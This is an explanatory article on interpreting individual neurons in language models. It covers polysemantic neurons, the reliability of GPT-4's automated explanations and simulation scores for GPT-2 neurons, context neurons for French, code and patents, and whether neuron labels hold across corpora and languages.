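*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives similar examples from a newer model, Gemma 3 270M. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron scored 0.93 on the automated interpretability measure, the highest of the three, so a good score does not rule out a mixture of concepts.

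### What evidence would separate the two accounts?

The two accounts overlap. If a model clusters sentences because they share features, "the neuron points towards a cluster" and "the neuron has a large loading for a feature" could describe the same thing. The random directions don't decide between them either, since a random direction also has some loading for every feature. But Nanda's account makes predictions that the geometric one does not:

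- **A feature should raise the activation wherever it occurs.** If someone rewrites a question about a song as dialogue in a novel, the neuron should still respond strongly. On the geometric account, the rewritten sentence moves to another region and may lose its high value.
- **Features should keep their order.** If songs beat dates in one corpus, they should beat dates in every corpus that contains both at similar strengths.
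- **The weaker features should appear lower down.** Sentences with dates should be unusually common at middling activations, including in the corpus where songs come first.

The simple version doesn't easily explain neuron 221. Wikipedia has plenty of text about songs, so if the neuron responded to the meanings of songs in general, we would expect some of those sentences to top the Wikipedia list. But the examples printed in the BERT study are about a stadium, a wartime pilot and a record contract. The neuron may respond to something narrower, such as questions about what a song means, which almost never appear in an encyclopedia. No one appears to have tested this by writing such questions in other styles.

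Other models provide better evidence for the third prediction. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of hidden states, which are closer to BERT's neurons than MLP units are. They ran news articles in four categories through Llama 3.2 3B and plotted each category's values for each coordinate. In the coordinates with the highest activations, each category formed a bell curve with its own centre and limited overlap with the others. For one coordinate, the articles near the centre of the technology curve were about computer chips, those near its upper end also used business language, and some near its lower end mentioned marathons.

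The team also tested whether these bands affect the model's behavior. In a version of GPT-2 trained to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, they set half the coordinates to zero. This cut accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. When they zeroed a coordinate only if its value lay within the target category's band, accuracy still fell by 78 points on the target but by only 1.5 on the others. The benefit was smaller in Llama, where zeroing only the values within the band reduced the loss on other news categories from 66 points to 48.

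This supports the idea that one coordinate carries several topics at different typical values. But the categories all came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the corpus changes. The curves also overlapped heavily in early layers and in coordinates with low activations. Their bell shape suggests that the worked example is too simple, because three features that switch on and off would produce separate spikes at 0, 2, 3 and 5. A smooth curve looks more like the sum of many small contributions.

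Elhage and colleagues looked beyond the examples that most strongly activated an MLP unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". In an informal, unblinded check, one author sorted around a thousand examples by hand and found that unrelated text was more common at low activations, especially after the model had rescaled the unit's output. The team later added a warning that clear top examples may only mean that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than its others, which is essentially Nanda's point.

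### Three cases to tell apart

When explanations from two corpora disagree, the neuron may have one broad concept that each corpus shows only in part. Elhage and colleagues found a unit that appears to be active on numbers only when they count people. Someone who studied it in football reports might label it "crowd sizes", while someone who used articles about towns might choose "populations". Each label would fit its own corpus but be too narrow. In such cases, researchers can look for what the explanations share and test that broader label on a third kind of text.

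A neuron may instead respond to **several unrelated features**, like the unit that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. Any single phrase that covered them all would be too vague to predict the neuron's activations. The separate explanations are all correct, though, and each should still work when its feature appears in an unfamiliar corpus. An accurate description would list the features, ideally with the typical activation for each.

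Alternatively, the neuron may have **no stable meaning**. Its top sentences in each corpus are then whichever group happens to lie furthest along the neuron's direction, and a new sentence on the same theme is not especially likely to activate it. In that case, neither a broader label nor a list of concepts will help. Such a neuron could still matter to the model as part of a larger combination of neurons. Shi and colleagues treat whether the model uses a direction as a separate, causal question.

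The BERT study doesn't show how common each case is. The steady word trends are evidence that at least some neurons have a stable meaning, but they don't show whether a particular neuron has one broad concept or several. The closest thing to a count comes from image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes a manual check of 128 units across their full range of activations. About 15% responded to related concepts throughout, which is consistent with one broad concept, while about 85% responded to unrelated ones. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found that 31% responded to unrelated concepts. Some activation ranges did not match any specific concept, which the paper tentatively attributes to its method of dividing up the ranges.

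## How well do GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons predict activity on new text?

The annotators in the BERT study recorded whether they saw a pattern in ten sentences, but nobody checked whether the pattern predicted a neuron's value on other sentences. OpenAI added that check in 2023 and automated the procedure, which let it cover every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each.

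### How the scoring works

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training text through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's value at every token.
2. For each neuron, find the five excerpts that contain its highest values. Give them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's value, and ask for a short explanation.
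3. Give GPT-4 the explanation alone, together with excerpts that played no part in step 2, and ask it to predict the neuron's value at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real values.

This correlation is the simulation score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The predictions run from 0 to 10 (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026), but they don't have to match the neuron's units because scale doesn't affect correlation.

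For the scores in its released dataset, OpenAI used ten excerpts per neuron in step 3, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. All ten come from GPT-2's training text, like the excerpts that GPT-4 read in step 2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't rely on random excerpts alone. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts contain little to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple explanation, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem.

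### Most explanations score poorly

The vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score over all neurons as 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but described most of these neurons as not very interesting.

A low score can mean that no short explanation fits the neuron, that GPT-4 wrote a bad one, or that GPT-4 failed to apply a good one when predicting activity. Lee and colleagues tested one possible cause of bad explanations, the format of the prompt. In their simplest version, the explaining model was given ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active, instead of text with the neuron's activation after every token. This raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125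 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them (0.121 versus 0.124). The prompt format therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4's low scores.

The same team also rated explanations by hand, without knowing which prompt had produced them. They used neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and looked at each neuron's recorded activations. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. On neurons selected the same way, explanations from that prompt had an average simulation score of only 0.23 when GPT-3.5 predicted the activations. The weaker simulator accounts for some of the gap, but an explanation can evidently satisfy an expert and still predict the neuron's activations poorly.

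OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Explaining directions instead of neurons helped far more. In layer 10, the team started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to match GPT-4's predictions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. That suggests the low scores are partly due to explaining single neurons, although a search for high-scoring directions will also favour any that score well because of flaws in the scoring method.

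### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues asked whether the high scores could be trusted. They randomly drew 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each one.

For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the explanation "colour-related words", the sentences would mention colours, and the neuron should be active on them. For the second set, the team searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

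The neuron counted as active if its value was above zero. This gives two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{strings that fit and activate}}{\text{strings that fit}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{strings that fit and activate}}{\text{strings that activate}}$$

Average precision, which falls when an explanation is too broad, was 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fitted an explanation failed to activate the neuron. Average recall, which falls when an explanation leaves out some of what activates the neuron, was 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations do contain information about their own neurons.

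Precision is easier to interpret than recall, which depends on how many sentences of each kind the team put in the test. A recall of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the explanations miss half of what activates these neurons in ordinary text.

GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. The days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them, and it also responded consistently to names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explanation left out the preceding "on", so it was both too broad, covering days without "on", and too narrow, excluding names that followed it.

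Another neuron, with the explanation "color-related words", was active on text describing a sky in shades of violet and pink. It was not active on text describing a garden in shades of magenta, perhaps because GPT-2 splits "magenta" into "mag" and "enta". But it was active on a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery.

Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Most of the activity the explanations missed was on text not clearly related to them, but that text often formed a coherent concept of its own. This is what we would expect if Nanda's account is right and one neuron can respond to several features.

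Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weaker over such a narrow range than over the full range. With 300 neurons, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which includes zero. The result means that someone choosing among high-scoring explanations gains nothing from preferring a score of 0.95 to one of 0.85. The team tested no low-scoring explanations, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.1.

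### How a wrong explanation can score 1

Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an invented neuron that is active only on "2000". Suppose GPT-4's explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of what it covers. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and GPT-4 predicts those activations correctly. The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If $n\%$ of excerpts in the corpus do, the chance of this is

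$$1-(1-n\%)^5\approx 5n\%$$

Suppose one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001. The chance of catching the error is then $1-0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the explanation would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Someone would need to read almost 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding a "2001".

Even a "2001" in the sample would lower the score only slightly. If each top excerpt contains one "2000", and GPT-4 predicts the same high value for both years, it will predict six peaks, five of them real. The correlation over all 640 tokens is then about $\sqrt{5/6}\approx 0.91$. For the score to drop below 0.8, three of the five random excerpts would have to contain "2001". In Huang and colleagues' test, by contrast, about half of the strings that fit the explanation would be "2001", so precision would be 0.5.

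The calculation slightly overstates the problem. Text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 too, so some top excerpts would reveal the error.

OpenAI's researchers found a real example during the original project, a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an explanation covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score, and that the measure depends disproportionately on recall. The original project's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering this neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad.

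In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which scoring methods detect such errors. They took correct labels for which inputs contain a concept, made them too broad by adding wrong labels or too narrow by deleting half of the correct ones at random, and checked whether the score fell. Correlation calculated on top and random samples failed at least one of the two tests, while correlation without this biased sampling passed both. So the weakness comes mostly from the choice of excerpts, and correlation can detect such errors when there is enough text.

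Using more text takes a lot of compute if GPT-4 has to predict a value for every token. EleutherAI proposed a task that takes less compute, in which a model only has to pick out the excerpts that activate a feature. This makes it practical to draw examples from the whole range of activations, including the middle. But the inactive excerpts are still chosen at random, so they would rarely include a "2001" or a "bus stop".

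### Did the test set too high a bar?

Huang and colleagues arguably tested a claim that OpenAI never made. GPT-4 based each explanation only on the excerpts with the highest activations. OpenAI said that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which leaves out its weaker activity. The re-test, however, counted a neuron as active whether its activation was 0.01 or 10.

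This is a reasonable objection to the recall figure. A higher threshold for counting the neuron as active would exclude much of its weak activity on unrelated text and probably improve recall.

Raising the activation threshold to meet the objection could not lift precision above 0.64. An explanation meant to describe a neuron's strongest responses should at least name things that activate it, but the strings that lowered precision fitted the explanation and left the neuron's activation at zero or below. These strings would still count as failures under a higher threshold, and some of the current successes would become failures too.

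A better threshold seems unlikely to improve the overall results by much. In a variant of the test, the team trained a linear probe, which labels a string as active if $w\,a+b>0$, where $a$ is the neuron's value. With a single neuron and positive $w$, this is the same as moving the threshold to $-b/w$. F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. The probe was not trained to maximize F1 directly, so another threshold might do somewhat better.

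For some neurons, no threshold would separate text that fits the explanation from text that doesn't. One such neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team took sentences with words such as "negligible" and "minor" and replaced those words with opposites such as "drastic" and "major". The neuron's activations had similar distributions on the original and edited sentences, so raising the threshold would remove both together. In a manual check of 100 explanations that missed some activity, at least six left out opposites that also activated the neuron.

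The defender has a better argument about precision, because many of the explanations are vague. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". One reads "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Read broadly, this explanation predicts activity on "Paris", which lowers precision if the neuron is inactive there. A narrower reading might miss real activity and lower recall. Some of the measured errors may therefore come from a mismatch between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's interpretations of an explanation. But a person using the explanation would also have to guess how broadly to read it.

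The defence explains part of the low recall and perhaps a little of the low precision, but accepting it makes an explanation less useful for other text. If "days of the week" describes only the strongest activations in GPT-2's training text, it can't be used to predict the neuron's activity in a corpus where those phrases are rare and something else produces the highest activations.

### Do the explanations identify neurons that matter?

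Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. They used interchange interventions, which swap values between inputs, as in the earlier example about years. If some neurons represent which country a prompt is about, for example, replacing their values with those from a prompt about France should change the model's answer to "The capital of Canada is" from "Ottawa" to "Paris".

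In general, for a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a neuron $a$ whose value on $s$ is $z$, the test is whether

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $M(s)$ is the model's state when it processes $s$, $M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)$ is its state when it processes $b$ with the neuron fixed at $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer from a state.

The team chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, and they used 256 pairs of inputs. Because swapping one neuron rarely changes an answer, they swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They chose each group at random, by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, or by how closely the neurons' values tracked the concept in the test inputs.

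Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, so the explanations would not have helped someone choose which neurons to edit to change how GPT-2 handles locations. The exception was numbers, where choosing by explanation beat random selection but did far worse than choosing by activation.

Selecting neurons by activation gave much better results. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had an unfair advantage because it used values from the test inputs themselves. But it shows that some MLP neurons do affect these tasks, so the explanations didn't perform poorly simply because there were no relevant neurons to find.

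Still, this is weaker evidence against the explanations than the precision figure is, because a neuron might respond to every place name and help GPT-2 with something other than recalling capitals. OpenAI had also said that its explanations cover only how a neuron responds to text, not how it affects the rest of the model.

OpenAI did run a test of effects, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaced a neuron's real values with GPT-4's predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed:

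$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The result is 1 if the predictions substitute perfectly for the real values, and 0 if they do no better than the average.

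The team found that the simulation score was a reasonable proxy for this more compute-intensive measure. This is consistent with the interchange result. A neuron with a tiny influence can score well on OpenAI's measure because it compares one small change with another, whereas the interchange test requires the neurons to change the answer.

### A higher score without reading the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness by re-examining a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. The data files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Chen tried a rule that uses neither the text nor the explanation. It predicts that the neuron is active on every token of the first five excerpts and inactive on the rest.

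The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. The rule did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used that order in its predictions. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, so its exact score is somewhat optimistic.

The rule works because half of the excerpts were chosen for containing high values. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on $k$ of the 64 tokens in each of the five top excerpts, and 0 everywhere else. With ten excerpts, the rule's correlation is

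$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k}{128-k}}$$

If the neuron is active on one token per top excerpt, this is only 0.09. With six active tokens it is 0.22, close to the average that Chen found, and with 50 it reaches 0.8. So if a neuron stays active through most of a passage, a simulator could score highly by identifying the right kind of passage, without distinguishing between individual tokens. To score highly on a neuron that responds to a single word, the simulator would also have to identify that word.

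GPT-4's explanations are not worse than having no explanation, because they help predict which tokens in an excerpt activate the neuron. The rule can't do this, since it treats every token in an excerpt alike. When Chen measured this skill separately, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.143 with the real values *within* excerpts. That correlation is low, but it accounts for most of GPT-4's overall score.

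The result also has little bearing on the 300 neurons in the earlier re-test. Chen's sample resembles GPT-2's neurons as a whole, most of which have poor explanations. A predictor that used only each excerpt's true average activation would have an average correlation of just 0.288, so for most neurons a score above 0.8 requires some success at predicting activations on individual tokens. But Chen's finding does undermine treating a score of 0.2 or 0.3 as a sign of partial understanding.

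### No direct test on another corpus

Each of these studies tested explanations on text that GPT-4 had not read when it wrote them. But "new text" meant different things:

| Test | Where the text came from | Different corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation score | Other excerpts from GPT-2's training text | No |
| Chen's re-scoring | The excerpts that OpenAI released | No |
| Huang and colleagues, precision | English sentences written by GPT-3.5 | New text, built to fit the explanation |
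| Huang and colleagues, recall | Sentences from a large, unnamed corpus that activate the neuron | Unclear |
| Huang and colleagues, interventions | Short English templates | New text, built for each task |

None of them scored the same explanation on two natural corpora and compared the results. Nobody appears to have published a test of these GPT-2 explanations on code or on text in another language. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, which is plausible but untested.

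Testing the explanations on code first would probably be more informative than starting with another human language. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, so if an explanation failed on Korean, it would be hard to tell whether the explanation was too narrow or the model couldn't process the text.

The precision result still matters for comparisons between corpora, because an overly broad explanation can make a neuron's meaning appear to change when its behavior is consistent. Suppose a neuron is active on days of the week only when they follow "on", but its explanation is "days of the week". The explanation's precision would be 0.9 in a newspaper where 90% of the days follow "on", and 0.1 in school timetables where 10% do. The neuron would be following the same rule in both, but a researcher might conclude that it means something different in timetables.

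## Do neurons labelled as detectors of French, code or patents respond only to those?

The best candidates for neurons with a stable meaning are context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text and on little else. If a neuron responds to French in this way, the label "French" should hold in any corpus. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched for context neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found MLP neurons that seemed to respond only to French, only to code in the programming language Go, or only to US patent documents.

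The researchers had expected language detection to be a good place to look for neurons that respond to only one feature. Whether a text is in French affects the prediction of nearly every token, so keeping that signal free of interference may justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

### How the search worked

The team started with a label and looked for a neuron that matched it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A one-neuron probe for French calculates

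$$P(\text{French})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\bar a+b)}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's average value over a passage, and training sets $w$ and $b$. Like the probe in Huang and colleagues' re-test of GPT-4's explanations, this amounts to a threshold on the neuron's value. The team shortlisted the neurons whose averages differed most between French and other passages, fitted probes to them, and scored the probes on passages they had kept out of training.

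The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of passages above the threshold that are French) and recall (the share of French passages that are above the threshold). Huang and colleagues swapped the two names.

The passages came from three collections:

| Collection | Passages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl) | 28,084 | Nine languages |
| Source files from GitHub | 5,397 | Nine programming and markup languages |
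| The Pile, Pythia's training data | 8,413 | Nine sources, including patents, legal text and medical abstracts |

All the French text comes from parliamentary debates, and the team warns that a probe may have detected a style or topic instead of a language. A neuron that responds to French political speech but not to French recipes would pass the test. The GitHub files contain licences and comments as well as code. The team skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, but probes for HTML and XML still performed worst, probably because those files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

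Because averages hide which words activate a neuron, the team also recorded the value at every token for the neurons that did best.

### What happens without the neuron

Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the seventh layer of the 1B model is active on that token only when it appears in Go code. The team suggests that context neurons help the model distinguish between uses of the same token.

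To test whether the model uses these neurons, the team set one neuron's activation to zero throughout and measured the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Removing a single neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

That last result is partly guaranteed, because setting a neuron to zero changes almost nothing outside French if the neuron is already close to zero there. The ablation is useful mainly because it shows that the model uses the neuron when it processes French.

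The drop from 8% to 0.2% could occur even if the label fits the larger model's neuron just as well, because the 6.9B model has about 43 times as many neurons and several of them may carry similar information. But the drop does mean that even an exact account of what that neuron responds to would explain very little about how the 6.9B model handles French.

### Corrections to the labels

Several labels turned out to be inaccurate on closer inspection. A label is too broad if it covers text that doesn't activate the neuron, and too narrow if it leaves out text that does.

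| First label | What the team found | Verdict on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Many code neurons are silent inside comments | Too broad |
| French text | The neuron is also active on French names, and other tokens tied to France, in text that isn't French | Too narrow |
| Titles of scientific papers | Titles explain less than half of the activations, and the rest are section titles | Too narrow |
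| Athletes in one sport | The neurons are active on words about that sport in general | Too narrow |
| Ice hockey players | The neuron seems to respond to Canada | Wrong |

The first two corrections are mostly about what a category includes. A comment in a Python file is usually English prose, so one could argue that the neuron's behavior is correct and the file's label is too coarse. The team similarly asks whether a French surname in an English sentence counts as French.

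Even so, a small error of this kind can make a neuron seem to change meaning in another corpus. In English newspapers, the French neuron's top examples would probably be names of French people and places, so a researcher might label it "France".

The hockey error is more serious because the label "hockey" would mislead anyone who used it outside the original data. A Canada neuron should respond to an article about Toronto's weather but not to one about a Swedish goalkeeper.

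### The comparison text decides the label

A probe only has to separate its positive examples from its negative ones, so what it finds depends largely on the choice of negatives. The team's example is a probe for politicians. If the negatives are other people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general, because few random tokens are names.

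This probably explains the hockey neuron. The athlete data contained surnames from five sports, so the hockey probe only had to separate hockey players from players of baseball, basketball and two kinds of football, and being Canadian is a good clue for that. If the negatives had included Canadian singers and politicians, the same neuron would have scored badly.

The proportion of negatives matters too, which helps to explain why the neuron for paper titles had an F1 above 0.95. In the team's data on scientific papers, about 26% of the examples were positive on average, whereas titles make up a tiny part of a real paper. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of title tokens and 1% of all other tokens:

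- If titles are 26% of the data, precision is $0.247/(0.247+0.0074)\approx 0.97$, and F1 is 0.96.
- If titles are 1% of the data, precision is $0.0095/(0.0095+0.0099)\approx 0.49$.

The neuron behaves the same way in both cases. The 1% of other tokens may also have a clear theme, as the section titles did, but random negatives would contain too few of them to show it.

Responses in unexpected kinds of text are even harder to rule out. The sample from the Pile had about 4.3 million tokens. If the French neuron also responded to something that occurs once in 10 million tokens, there would be only a 35% chance that the sample contained it, and a single occurrence would have no visible effect on an average. Reading the neuron's top examples wouldn't help either, because French text would fill the list.

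Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading a neuron's top examples within kinds of text that should contain hardly any French, such as GitHub files, so that French passages don't crowd out everything else. They say their context neurons appear monosemantic, but that proving it is extremely difficult.

### Are code neurons specific to one language?

Later studies have mostly looked at sets of neurons in newer models. They show which neurons different kinds of text share, but a result about a set may not hold for each neuron in it.

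Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared code in 11 languages with English Wikipedia. For each MLP unit, they measured how often its value was above zero in each language, rescaled these frequencies to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_z q_z\log q_z$$

Here $q_z$ is the rescaled frequency for language $z$. Entropy is low if the unit is active mainly in one or two languages. The team then removed the units they had selected for each language and measured how much worse the model predicted text in every language.

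In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for most languages, but less well for C# and Java, which the model represents much like several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, which had further training mainly on code, only the English units clearly mattered more to their own language than to the others. So in that model it was easier to separate prose from code than one programming language from another.

However, selecting neurons by how often they are active does not reliably find the ones a model needs for a given language. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used the same method on Llama 3.1 8B and then had the model write programs. Removing the "Python" neurons reduced the model's Python score by 7.7% and its JavaScript score by 36.4%. Removing the "Java" neurons slightly improved its Java score.

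Multiplying each neuron's activation by how sensitive the loss is to that neuron gave better results. Each language's set includes only neurons whose score for that language was at least 1.5 times their score for any other. The sets include attention neurons as well as MLP units.

| Model | Neurons removed | Go score | Python score | JavaScript score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 315 for Go | −87.7% | −3.9% | +7.5% |
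| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,656 for Python | −22.8% | −82.9% | −77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6,110 for Go | −94.0% | −7.1% | −6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9,400 for Python | −4.3% | −42.9% | −1.2% |

Single-digit changes mean little here, since removing 315 randomly chosen neurons from Llama raised its Java score by 8.6%. But the Go result is clear, because removing fewer than one in 4,000 of Llama's neurons took away most of its ability to write Go and barely affected Python.

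The label "Python" is much less accurate for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's Python neurons matter almost as much for JavaScript, while Qwen's hardly matter for it, so a label that fits one model may not fit another. The Qwen result needs some caution, because removing 9,400 random neurons reduced Qwen's Python score by 28.6%.

### Mathematics, code and ordinary text

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how six models process chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. These models divide each MLP layer into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. For each kind of text, the team selected the 6.25% of units that added most to the layer's output. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 6%.

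Sets of units from different samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58% to 74%, while sets from different kinds of text overlapped by 15% to 24%. So the kind of text strongly affects which units matter, but sets from different kinds still share two to four times as many units as expected by chance. Only 28% to 40% of the units in a typical set were absent from all the other sets.

Part of the difference comes from the format of the text. The team had both multiple-choice questions and free-form text for most subjects. Neuron sets from the same subject but different formats overlapped by 35%, averaged over several set sizes, compared with 61% to 67% when the format was also the same. A researcher who used exam questions to identify "medicine neurons" could easily have included some that respond to the exam format instead of medicine.

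In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", to estimate which MLP units change the answer in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Across 46 tasks, the top 0.1% of units overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same broad group and 3.0% between tasks in different groups.

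Arithmetic, logic and code fell into one group, separate from grammar. Disabling the units for a grammar task reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. So if someone labelled a unit "code" after studying only programs, arithmetic would be one of the first things to test it on.

*RACE* (2026) compared mathematics, Python problems and Wikipedia text. About 26% of the selected attention neurons were common to all three, and the overlap for MLP neurons was lower. This suggests that MLP neurons are more likely than attention neurons to be specific to one kind of text.

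None of these overlaps shows whether a shared neuron has the same meaning in each kind of text. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) come closer to answering that in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave Llama 3 models the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the MLP units that mattered in all three formats. They labelled each unit separately in each format, based on patterns in the sums that activated it most. A label might be that the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder.

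Only 30.6% of the shared units in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Most of the changes were partial. A unit can have several labels, and the labels from any two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average, where 1 means identical. A unit also gets a label only if the pattern fits at least 60% of the way, so a drop in fit from 61% to 59% counts as a change.

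The units' effects were more consistent than their labels. The team took additions and subtractions that the model got right as code or as word problems but wrong as symbols. Copying the shared units' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the answers, while copying the values of the same number of random units corrected almost none. So the shared units' values affect the rest of the model in much the same way in every format. The setup favours agreement, since these units are all in later layers and every prompt leads to a single number as output.

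### Legal text

The newer work on law also has a problem with format. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice legal questions from China, the US and Switzerland, along with tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each of the seven tasks, they selected the 0.5% of attention and MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer.

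The number of neurons common to all seven tasks varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B had none out of 1,305, while Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055 out of 5,570 (37%). After the team excluded these common neurons, switching off a task's remaining neurons mostly harmed only that task. The neuron sets for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly with each other in five of the seven models. In four of those five, they also overlapped substantially with the sets for medicine and common sense.

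I doubt that these neurons are specific to law. Switching off a task's neurons often reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the common-sense test, where guessing between the two options would get about half the questions right. The models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, switching off *random* neurons raised the score on Swiss law from 14% to 44%, which is hard to explain if the score mainly reflects legal knowledge.

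The selected neurons may therefore have more to do with answering a certain kind of question than with law. Recording their activations on contracts, court judgments and ordinary prose could test this, as the Pythia study did with patents.

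## Does a neuron keep its meaning from one language to another?

Novels and patents differ in topic as well as style. Translation allows a cleaner comparison because the content can stay the same while nearly every word changes. If a neuron responds to cold weather in English, German and Hindi, its explanation probably concerns the idea rather than particular words.

Studies of "language neurons" often run three questions together:

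- **Activity:** Are the same neurons active in both languages?
- **Meaning:** Do they respond to the same concept in both?
- **Effect:** Does changing them alter the model's output in the same way in both?

Whether an explanation carries over to another language depends on what the neuron responds to there, not on whether it is active or influences the output. A neuron could be active in both English and German but need two explanations because it responds to dogs in English and to legal terms in German. Another could respond to dogs in both languages but influence the output only in English.

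### Neurons that are active in both languages

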